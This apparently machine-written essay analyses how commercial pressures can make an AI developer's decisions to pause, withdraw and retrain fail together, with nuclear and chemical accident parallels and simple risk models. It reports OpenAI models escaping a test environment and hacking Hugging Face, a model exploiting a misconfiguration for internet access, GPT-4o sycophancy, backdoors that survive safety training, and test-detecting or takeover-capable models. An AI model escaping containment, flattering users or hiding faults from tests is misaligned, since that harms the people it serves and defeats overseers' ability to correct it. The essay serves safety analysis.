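# How commercial and organizational pressures can weaken an AI developer's decisions to pause, withdraw and retrain

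## The three correction decisions and what a common cause is

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose models and sell access to them. When one of these companies finds that a model is dangerous or behaves badly, it can make three main kinds of correction decision. It can pause, stopping or delaying the training or internal use of more capable models until it has met some safety condition. It can withdraw a model that people already use, by removing access for some or all of them or by restoring an earlier version. Or it can retrain the model to remove the misbehaviour, which includes choosing to discard the flawed version and start from a sounder one.

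A developer makes its decisions to pause, withdraw and retrain under the same executives, against the same rivals and out of the same budget. People who plan for AI accidents often count the three as separate layers of protection, so that if one fails another may still hold. The more these shared conditions determine each decision, the closer the three come to being a single protection.

### Pausing

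Developers create a model through a training run, a long computation on thousands of chips in which software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its output. They usually start with pretraining on an enormous body of text, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that scored well. A pause can mean delaying a run that has not started, halting one in progress, or barring staff and automated systems from using a finished model inside the company.

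OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company then stopped. It immediately halted research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one workload at a time. It also suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold after those two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Work on customer products never stopped, according to Fortune. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)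 describes a second pause in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said this pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

An incident triggered each of these pauses. Developers also try to set triggers in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical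 model, it must "halt further development". In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Who decides on a pause depends on its size. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Much less senior staff can decide on smaller pauses. Since the summer, when OpenAI's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have had 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule lets an on-call engineer stop one experiment, but not the whole programme.

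The developer bears nearly all the burden of a pause, because users lose only a future model they have not yet seen. The developer's research is delayed, its chips sit idle or go to other work, and its rivals carry on. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

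### Withdrawing a deployed model

Deployment means making a model available to users, through an app or through an interface that other companies build into their own software. The model normally runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can restrict or cut off access at any time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes options that range from mild to severe. At the mild end, a developer blocks particular users or caps hourly requests. It can also filter outputs, remove the model's access to tools, or prohibit high-stakes uses. At the severe end, it withdraws the model from the market or even destroys it.

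One of their invented cases shows why the milder measures matter. A company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users discover that automated agents built on the model can now run without interruption, whereas before they stalled every hour. Some of those agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the culprits. In a second case, attackers defeat the company's filters faster than it can patch them, and the only adequate response is to remove the model completely.

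A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version, lies between those extremes. OpenAI carried one out in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached users on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, as a stopgap. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because a sudden switch could have made the service unstable.

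Signals that a model should be withdrawn come from monitoring, user complaints and sometimes the press. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a round-the-clock security team pick up these signals and escalate them to the company's chief information security officer, with some restrictions applied automatically when a failure moves too fast for a meeting. Withdrawal hurts more people than a pause does. Customers may have built products on the model, and some will leave for a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone relied on either by then. Those cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model central to its business.

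### Retraining

Withdrawal takes a bad model away from people, and retraining tries to repair it. The same GPT-4o fault called for both decisions. To prepare an update, OpenAI takes a pretrained model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April the company added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Retraining meant revisiting that mixture. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes changes to the core training techniques alongside the rollback.

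Evidence that a model needs retraining may appear well before release. Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good, though none of the ones used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. Research and product teams usually do the retraining, but whoever approves a launch decides whether a doubt is serious enough to send the model back.

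The time and cost of retraining vary enormously. A light round of further training may take days, while discarding a base model throws away months of computation. A developer under pressure will prefer the light version, which may only hide the fault. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a planted "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. If the company cannot easily tell a fixed model from one that merely passes its tests, the choice between patching and discarding depends on judgment and on what the company can afford.

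### The argument about a single critical attempt

Some of the concern about these decisions rests on the argument that developers may not get a second chance. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field, argues that this method fails for a sufficiently capable AI. A model able to defeat its overseers could, in its first serious failure, take away their power to stop or repair it. Tests on weaker models would give limited reassurance, because those models were never able to do this. Dung and Mai describe one way this could happen, in which a model behaves well until people have deployed it or made it more capable, and does harm only once they can no longer prevent it.

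Others doubt that the break will be so sharp. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker models should fail first, in ways that people survive and can study, and the break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a warning. But a warning helps only if the developer acts on it, so the gradual view, if anything, makes the correction decisions more important. On Yudkowsky's view, pausing matters most, because developers can withdraw or retrain a model only while they still control it.

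The OpenAI framework includes a weaker version of this concern. One of its five tests for tracking a capability closely is that the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Even when nobody can undo the harm, the developer can still correct the next model.

### What a common cause is

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in ten thousand times. If the pumps instead share a power supply that causes a tenth of each pump's failures, both fail slightly more than once in a thousand times. That is almost eleven times as often as with independent failures, although neither pump has become less reliable.

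The power supply is a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several safeguards more likely to fail at once. The concept comes from reliability engineering, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 guide, *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment*, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Nuclear analysts model obvious links such as a shared power supply separately, and tend to keep the term for links they have not spelled out. The wider sense, which includes the obvious links, is more useful for companies. Most of the plant studies the agency had seen by then found that common cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

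The standard defence against common cause failure is diversity, meaning safeguards that work in different ways. The IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as safe from such failures, but warns analysts to look for identical parts inside them. At the Surry nuclear plant, analysts found that steam could disable all three lines of a backup water system, even though electric motors drove two of the pumps and a turbine drove the third. Pausing, withdrawing and retraining are similarly diverse because they use different tools, involve different staff and happen at different times, but they may share one part, the company that decides on them.

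Common causes of failed correction can lie in the model, outside the company, or inside it. A model that detects tests and behaves well during them could cause all three decisions to fail, since nobody pauses, withdraws or retrains a model over a fault that the tests do not reveal. Dung and Mai have made the most direct study of shared weaknesses in the model. In their example, which resembles that of the pumps, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred.

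They then check seven alignment techniques (methods of training or design meant to keep a model from causing harm) against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. They judge that three of the cheapest techniques might fail under the same five conditions: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. The last two are each exposed to one more. All three depend on the same basic training process. The counts come from the two researchers' own theoretical judgments, which they call exploratory, and are not measured correlations.

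Dung and Mai's comparison of technical methods includes one condition about companies, a low "willingness or capability" to pay for safety. Two techniques avoid most of the other conditions but fail on this one. They are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs. Dung and Mai expect private developers to reject both for fear of falling behind, which would leave a less diverse set of techniques.

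Outside events can also disable several decisions at once. If thieves copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, the developer can neither recall that copy nor retrain it. A government can also take a decision away from the company, as when one ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The causes discussed below come from inside the company and work differently, because they influence people who can still choose.

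### Inability and unwillingness

A correction can fail because the developer is unable or unwilling to make it. A developer is unable to withdraw a model whose weights have been stolen, for example, or to train out a misbehaviour that no known method removes. An unwilling developer has the warning and the means to act but carries on, though it may do so in good faith. OpenAI could have held back the GPT-4o update, but launched it because it trusted favourable numbers over its testers' unease. A rough test is whether the correction would still have failed if the people in charge had wanted it. If so, the developer was unable to make it.

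Over time, it becomes harder to tell whether a company cannot act or has chosen not to, because its earlier choices can leave it unable to act. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control of access to their models, to write the right to restrict a model into customer contracts, and to arrange fallbacks for customers who would lose service. These measures cost money before anything has gone wrong, and monitoring does too. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. A company cannot respond to a signal it has not paid to collect, and by the time of an incident, an earlier spending decision looks like a technical limit.

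Four causes inside a company affect both. Race pressure is the harm a developer expects from losing time to its rivals. Revenue dependence is how much the developer's income, financing or valuation relies on keeping its models in use and improving. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether staff raise warnings, pass them on and act on them. The last cause is the judgment of the leaders who hold final authority, which is the power to make a correction decision that nobody else inside the company can overrule.

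## How one cause inside a company can defeat all three decisions

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted violently with the methyl isocyanate (MIC) inside. Toxic gas drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American chemical company Union Carbide. It had several safeguards against such an accident that worked on different principles, as reliability engineers recommend, but almost all of them were off, idle or inadequate at the same time.

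### The idle safeguards at Bhopal

At a press conference in March 1985, Union Carbide's director of health and safety, Ron Van Mynen, listed the Bhopal plant's safeguards. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces his list. Refrigeration should have kept the methyl isocyanate (MIC) at 0°C to slow any reaction, and an alarm should have sounded if the tank reached 11°C. Operators were supposed to test samples every day. If they found contamination, they could reprocess the MIC, destroy it, or move it into a spare tank that was meant to stay empty. If gas still escaped, a scrubber would neutralise it with caustic soda and a flare tower would burn it.

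*The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, which campaigns for the survivors, quotes Union Carbide's report on the plant's condition that night. The tank was at 15 to 20°C. The scrubber had been on standby since 23 October, after the plant stopped making MIC with 183,000 pounds of it still in storage. The flare tower was out of service for maintenance. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) adds that the plant had moved the refrigeration to another area and that corroded piping had disabled the flare.

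Engineers Ireland lists further faults. The temperature alarm did not work, nobody logged the tank's temperature, operators ignored a pressure gauge they thought was faulty, and the spare tank was not empty. Some equipment would have been inadequate even in working order. The scrubber was too small for a release of this size, and the water curtain, a wall of spray, reached 10 metres, but the scrubber's stack was 30 metres high.

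The alarm also depended on the refrigeration. Without it, the tank was warmer than the alarm's setting before any water arrived, so even a working alarm could not have given a useful signal. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, puts only 75 minutes between an operator noticing raised pressure and the report of a gas release in the process area. Union Carbide accepted in its own report that the contents of a colder tank would have reacted more slowly, giving people considerably more time.

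Cost-cutting explains some of these failures much better than others. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the plant sold far less than its owners had predicted, its pesticide cost four times as much to make as in the United States, and the company had already decided to close it. The accident happened during the last production run. A United Nations University table of failures inside the plant includes staff cuts, lack of investment in safety and cost-cutting. This evidence is about the plant as a whole, so connecting it to particular devices takes some inference.

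The refrigeration is the safeguard most likely to have been shut off to save money, since a plant about to close had little reason to keep paying for it. Saving money could also explain why the flare's corroded piping was still awaiting repair, although profitable plants take flares down for maintenance too. Union Carbide's report links the scrubber's standby to the end of MIC production, which suggests bad operating judgment as much as a saving, because the tanks were still full. Cuts in the plant's last years cannot explain the size of the scrubber or the reach of the water curtain, which were design choices. The Indian government hoped to prove that the company had saved money on the design too. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports that the government was preparing to accuse the company of "major design shortcuts" compared with its plant in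 West Virginia.

People still dispute how the water got into the tank. In March 1985 Union Carbide's executives said they found the quantity hard to explain. They thought an accidental connection unlikely because the plant's pipe fittings were labelled, colour-coded and of different sizes, but the chairman, Warren Anderson, declined to allege malice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The company came to argue that someone had sabotaged the tank. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* notes that the company had only limited access to documents and staff during its first investigation. It later arranged the publication of further findings, which Kalelkar presented in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988).

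The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2014), a journal for chemical engineers, presents the sabotage theory along with two others. In one, water from routine pipe-washing entered the tank. In the other, water and other contaminants seeped in over many weeks. Everyone on shift that night disputed the sabotage account. Kok, Choong and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Bhopal gas tragedy* that nobody will ever know exactly how the water reached the tank.

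Sabotage is one possible explanation of how the water got in, but it doesn't explain why the safeguards were idle. The company argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. But refrigeration slows the reaction whoever lets the water in, and a saboteur in December could not have put the scrubber on standby in October. A better argument in the company's favour is that the scrubber was too small and would probably have failed to contain the gas even if it had been running. Restoring every idle device might have reduced the disaster without preventing it.

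Bhopal is good evidence that one struggling organization can let many different safeguards lapse together, but weaker evidence that a single motive caused every lapse. The link between motive and lapse is more direct at an AI developer, because a pause or withdrawal happens only if the company decides on it, whereas the scrubber on standby at Bhopal was equipment that someone neglected.

### A threshold for acting on a warning

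A simple model can represent that decision. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured its quantities at a real company. A developer that receives a warning makes a correction when

w × c × p × H > L × d + R

The left side is the harm the decision-maker takes into account. H is the harm the company would bear if it did nothing and things went wrong, and p is the probability of that. The share of the warning that reaches the decision-maker is c, which depends on the safety culture. The weight the decision-maker puts on the harm is w, where 1 means full weight. The right side is the cost of correcting. L is the cost of each week lost to rivals, so it measures race pressure, d is the number of weeks lost, and R is the revenue lost.

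Suppose H is 1,000 (in millions of dollars, for example), p is 5%, and each lost week costs 5. If the whole warning reaches the leader and the leader gives it full weight, the left side is 50. A pause takes eight weeks and loses no revenue, so it costs 40. A withdrawal takes two weeks and loses 30 in revenue, so it also costs 40. Retraining takes four weeks and loses 10 in revenue, so it costs 30. All three costs are below 50, so the company makes all three corrections. The table shows what happens when one condition at a time gets worse.

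| Condition | Harm taken into account | Cost of pause | Cost of withdrawal | Cost of retraining | Corrections made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | All three |
| A lost week costs 12 | 50 | 96 | 54 | 58 | None |
| Revenue losses are four times higher | 50 | 40 | 130 | 60 | Pause only |
| Half the warning is lost, or the leader gives it half weight | 25 | 40 | 40 | 30 | None |

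In the example, race pressure can defeat all three decisions, while revenue dependence defeats only two. Race pressure increases the loss from delay, so it defeats the pause first, because that is the slowest correction. The company gives up the pause once the loss from each week of delay reaches 6.25, and gives up withdrawal and retraining at 10. Under revenue dependence, it gives up withdrawal when revenue losses rise by a third and retraining when they triple. No increase makes it give up the pause, but only because the example assumes that a pause loses no revenue. That assumption would be wrong for a company whose investors are paying for the next model.

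Culture and leadership shrink the left side, which is the same for all three decisions. A loss of a fifth stops both the pause and the withdrawal, and a loss of two-fifths stops retraining as well. Small losses also compound, so corrections can fail even if neither the staff nor the leader does anything that looks reckless. If staff soften a warning by 15% on its way up, the leader sees a harm of 42.5 and still makes every correction. If the leader then discounts it by another 15%, the figure drops to about 36, and only retraining goes ahead.

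Two causes can combine in the same way. If the cost of a lost week rises from 5 to 6, all three corrections still pass. They also pass if a tenth of the warning is lost instead. If both happen, the pause costs 48 against a harm of 45, and the company keeps training. An investigator who examined each change separately would find that neither explained the decision.

The model includes only the harm that the company would bear. It leaves out damage to everyone else, even if that damage would be ten times as large, so a company with perfect culture and leadership will still correct too rarely from the public's point of view. The model also treats a correction as all or nothing, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped some activities and let others continue. If a pause costs 12 a week, a company that refuses an eight-week pause would still accept a four-week one, which costs 48, provided the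 shorter pause removed the danger. Race pressure may therefore lead to shorter pauses more often than to outright refusals.

Changing one condition while holding the others fixed is also artificial. A company in a close race may promote people who ship quickly, which changes its culture, and a leader whose company is short of money may come to doubt that p is 5%. Because of these connections, race pressure and revenue dependence would have wider effects than the table shows.

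### How likely all three are to fail together

The threshold model describes one warning at one company. A second illustrative calculation applies the example of the two cooling pumps to the three decisions. Suppose that when a serious warning arrives, the company is compromised with probability 0.2, meaning that one or more of the four causes has already biased its decisions. In a compromised company, each of the three decisions fails with probability 0.6. In a sound company, each fails with probability 0.05, through honest mistakes or bad luck.

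Someone who looked at the decisions one at a time would see each of them fail 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). If the three were independent, all of them would fail together in 0.16³, or 0.4%, of cases. Because they share the state of the company, the right sum is

0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.0432 + 0.0001 = 4.3%

That is more than ten times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from cases where the company is compromised, since all three decisions fail at a sound company only about once in 8,000 times.

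A company that has failed at one decision is therefore more likely to fail at the next. If a company has wrongly declined to pause, the chance that it is compromised rises from 20% to 75%, because compromised companies account for 12 percentage points of the 16% chance of that failure. The chance that it will also fail to withdraw the model then rises from 16% to 46%. After both have failed, retraining fails 59% of the time. Once the first protection fails, the others are much less reliable, so a regulator has less reason to take comfort from them.

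Halving the 0.05, perhaps with better tests or faster rollback tools, would make each decision a little more reliable but leave the chance of all three failing at 4.3%. Halving the 0.2, so that companies are compromised half as often, would cut that chance to 2.2%. Halving the 0.6 would cut it to about 0.55%, because the reduction applies to each of the three decisions. This is difficult because the protection has to work inside a company that is already under pressure, but moving one decision outside the company has a similar effect.

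This calculation assumes that a compromised company is equally bad at all three decisions, but the threshold model gives reason to doubt that. When the loss from a week's delay is set at 8, race pressure prevents the pause but not the withdrawal or retraining. Companies can also be compromised to different degrees. The calculation best fits failures of culture and leadership, because these affect every decision. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, similarly argued that culture can affect all of an organization's defences.

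### How risk analysts have modelled management

Engineers faced this problem in nuclear plants and on oil platforms long before AI developers did. In a probabilistic risk analysis, they list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate how likely each step is, given the steps before it. As Ghosh and Apostolakis explain in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), these analyses mostly left the organization out, or accounted for it only through the uncertainty in other numbers.

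One of Ghosh and Apostolakis's examples resembles the problem of the three correction decisions. At one nuclear plant, investigators found strong evidence that a single weakness in how the organization set priorities had caused the main hardware failures in two dissimilar systems, a start-up boiler and a steam valve. Analysts model common causes of failure among identical parts, such as the four emergency diesel generators that became unusable in 1999 because each had a switch in the wrong position. They typically do not model them across different kinds of equipment, which Ghosh and Apostolakis call "particularly troubling".

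Their account of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio describes a case that closely resembles a decision about withdrawal. In late 2001 the American regulator suspected leaks in the lid of the reactor vessel and was preparing to order the plant to shut down by December for a full inspection. The operator supplied more information and won permission to keep running until February. The inspection then found that boric acid had eaten away some 70 pounds of steel, so that in places only a thin inner lining held the pressure. Signs had been appearing for years, including air filters that clogged far too often, but nobody had connected them.

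The plant's own investigators blamed an inadequate focus on safety and a habit of treating symptoms as minor. They also observed that senior staff bonuses rewarded production more than safety. In the threshold model, this means the warning became weaker as it passed up the organization, and the people at the top had reason to give it less weight.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, and Dean Murphy developed the system, action and management (SAM) method for including such influences in a risk model. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) starts with an ordinary risk model of the physical system. It then adds the decisions and actions that change the probabilities in that model, and the management factors, such as incentives and training, that shape those decisions.

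The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* works through the method for a ship that loses power and runs aground. At the level of the system, the analyst estimates the chance that the crew fails to control the drift, that the ship strikes bottom, and that oil escapes through the breach. At the level of actions, poor maintenance makes the loss of power more likely, and an unskilled crew makes grounding more likely once the power has gone. At the level of management, the time and money allowed for upkeep largely determine the quality of maintenance, and personnel policy affects the skill of the crew. In simplified notation, with m for a state of management and a for an action,

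P(accident) = Σ P(m) × P(a given m) × P(accident given a)

where the sum runs over every combination of m and a. The calculation with the compromised company has the same form, with two states of management and no separate level for actions.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell also offer several accounts of how people form the intention to act. In one, people reason about consequences, as in the threshold model. In another, they do so within limits, and in a third, they follow rules. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing top-priority alerts is a rule, so an engineer who follows it doesn't need to estimate the consequences of losing a week. Race pressure can still affect such a rule, but mainly when managers write it or decide whether to keep it.

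Paté-Cornell applied the method to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that burned in July 1988, killing 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve, which put a pump out of service, and had fitted a cover plate called a blind flange in the valve's place. The night operators did not know this and tried to start the pump, which caused a leak. *Managing Fire Risk Onboard Offshore Platforms* (Paté-Cornell, 1995) traces the accident from that leak through a series of explosions to the platform's collapse.

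Her analysis of emergency water pumps shows how one event can disable both a pump and its backup. In her simplified system, an electric pump needs a power source, cables and a working motor, and a manual pump needs an operator, a clear path and a working mechanism. Both need water. Pumping fails if the water supply fails, or if each pump loses at least one of its own three requirements. That makes ten ways to fail, and a fire makes all of them more likely at once. On the night of the fire, the diesel fire pumps were in manual mode and nobody could reach them.

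In her diagram of causes, Paté-Cornell places the company above the fire. She traces many of the decisions to pressure to produce as much as possible while spending little on construction and upkeep. Equipment was crowded together on a small deck, so fire spread quickly. Skimping on maintenance weakened the safety equipment. Too few experienced people were on board, and temporarily promoted junior staff filled critical posts. A British public inquiry likewise blamed the operator, Occidental Petroleum, for faulty training and safety procedures, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *British Report Faults Oxy for ’88 Rig Blast* (1990).

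Paté-Cornell also suggests that managers accept such risks because they avoid small, visible problems that would interrupt production and dismiss large accidents that are unlikely to happen while they are in charge. The same reasoning would lead an AI executive to set w below 1 without any ill will, since a pause would cost the company money this quarter and the accident may never happen.

*The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) applies a different method to nuclear plants. Analysts there work with minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that together cause an accident. The paper recalculates the probability of such a combination to include the organization's influence, then tests how much organizational improvements would reduce it. The method suits plants because, as Apostolakis points out, they are highly structured bureaucracies where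 staff carry out work as a standard sequence of tasks. A repair, for example, goes through planning, scheduling and execution in much the same way every time. A decision to withdraw a leading AI model has no such routine for an analyst to break into steps.

### What the numbers rested on

The equations in these models are more solid than the numbers. In *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996) review three studies, of Piper Alpha, the space shuttle's heat shield and patients under anaesthesia. They write that they "coarsely quantified" the links between management, actions and failures, using statistics where they had them but mostly expert opinion. Paté-Cornell's 1995 article gives the equations for the fire pumps without numerical estimates. Murphy and Paté-Cornell illustrated their framework with a hypothetical case of hazardous materials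 transport, and Davoudian and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a single cut set.

Nearly thirty years later, the basis was still similar. In *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*, Ren, Nane and colleagues (2024) studied the Dutch construction industry using structured expert judgement, which systematically collects and combines specialists' estimates.

Analysts can also find organizational causes too easily. The National Academies criticize an oil-spill study that assumed human error caused 80% of the risk and technical failure 20%. An analyst who traces causes back far enough can link almost any failure to someone's decision, so the percentage depends on where the tracing stops. The analyst may also count the same mistake twice, once as a human error and again as the technical fault it produced. Anyone who attributes a failed AI correction to "culture"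 faces this problem, and should be able to say which warning was lost and where.

Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a review of 48 events at American nuclear plants, which found human errors among the root causes of 37 and sorted 270 separate errors by type. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI developers, and they would be hard to compile. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they have been making serious correction decisions for only a few years. Outsiders hear about the pauses and withdrawals that happen, but rarely about the ones that executives considered and rejected, so they cannot calculate how often a decision fails. The companies also change their procedures quickly, so data from before OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule would not show how it handled alerts afterward.

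Expert judgement could fill some of the gap, as it did for Piper Alpha. Analysts could ask safety staff how often warnings reach the people who decide, or how likely a withdrawal would be if it cost a tenth of revenue. But the best-informed experts are current or recent employees of the developers. Current employees depend on the company they would be assessing for their jobs and shares, and former employees may have left because they disagreed with it.

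## Race pressure

### How lost time affects each decision

If a developer pauses training while its closest rival continues at the same speed, it loses a week of its lead for each week of the pause. A developer that is twelve weeks ahead and pauses for eight would have a four-week lead left, and a second pause of the same length would put it four weeks behind. How much this matters depends on how much the developer thinks a lead helps it attract customers, recruits and investment, and gives it a better model to help build the next one.

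Withdrawing a model doesn't have to slow research. OpenAI took about a day to return GPT-4o's users to an earlier version, and its training teams could keep working in the meantime. But rivals can gain users, because some people who lose a model will try a competitor's, and a business that has rewritten its software for another supplier has little reason to switch back. The developer loses fewer users when it can offer an older version that is nearly as good, so a rollback is much easier to accept than complete removal.

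Retraining diverts researchers and chips from the next model, which delays its release. A light repair causes less delay, so race pressure is more likely to lead a developer to patch a model hastily than to refuse to retrain it.

Race pressure probably weakens pauses most, partly because, as in the threshold model, a pause is usually the slowest of the three corrections. A withdrawal tends to follow harm that users have seen, and they keep complaining until the company acts. A pause prevents harm from a model nobody outside the company has used, so few people complain if it never happens. A company can also estimate how long a rollback will take, but a pause lasts until the company meets a safety condition, and it may not know how long that will take.

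### A model of teams racing to be first

Economists who study AI competition still start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

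A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

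Two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both begin at full safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams keep cutting. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, so the teams stop. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team still wins half the time.

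In general, teams without information choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no incentive to undercut it. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader builds its AI with an 80% chance of disaster.

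With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes a race safer in every case. Adding teams makes it more dangerous, although it can help when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then rarely a weak team taking desperate risks. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, since a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to skimp on safety.

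Several of the model's assumptions fit today's developers badly. It assumes one race with one winner, but real companies release AI systems every few months and share the market, so a company that loses eight weeks can recover. Assuming a single winner makes more sense to someone who expects the first system of a certain strength to decide the race permanently. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally. Smaller accidents do not. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to stop some of its research and its rivals did not. This unequal harm gives a developer more reason for caution than the model allows.

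### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models why two firms that would both rather stop might not.

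Each firm in the model advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end all profits, and this risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Stopping ends the risk, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

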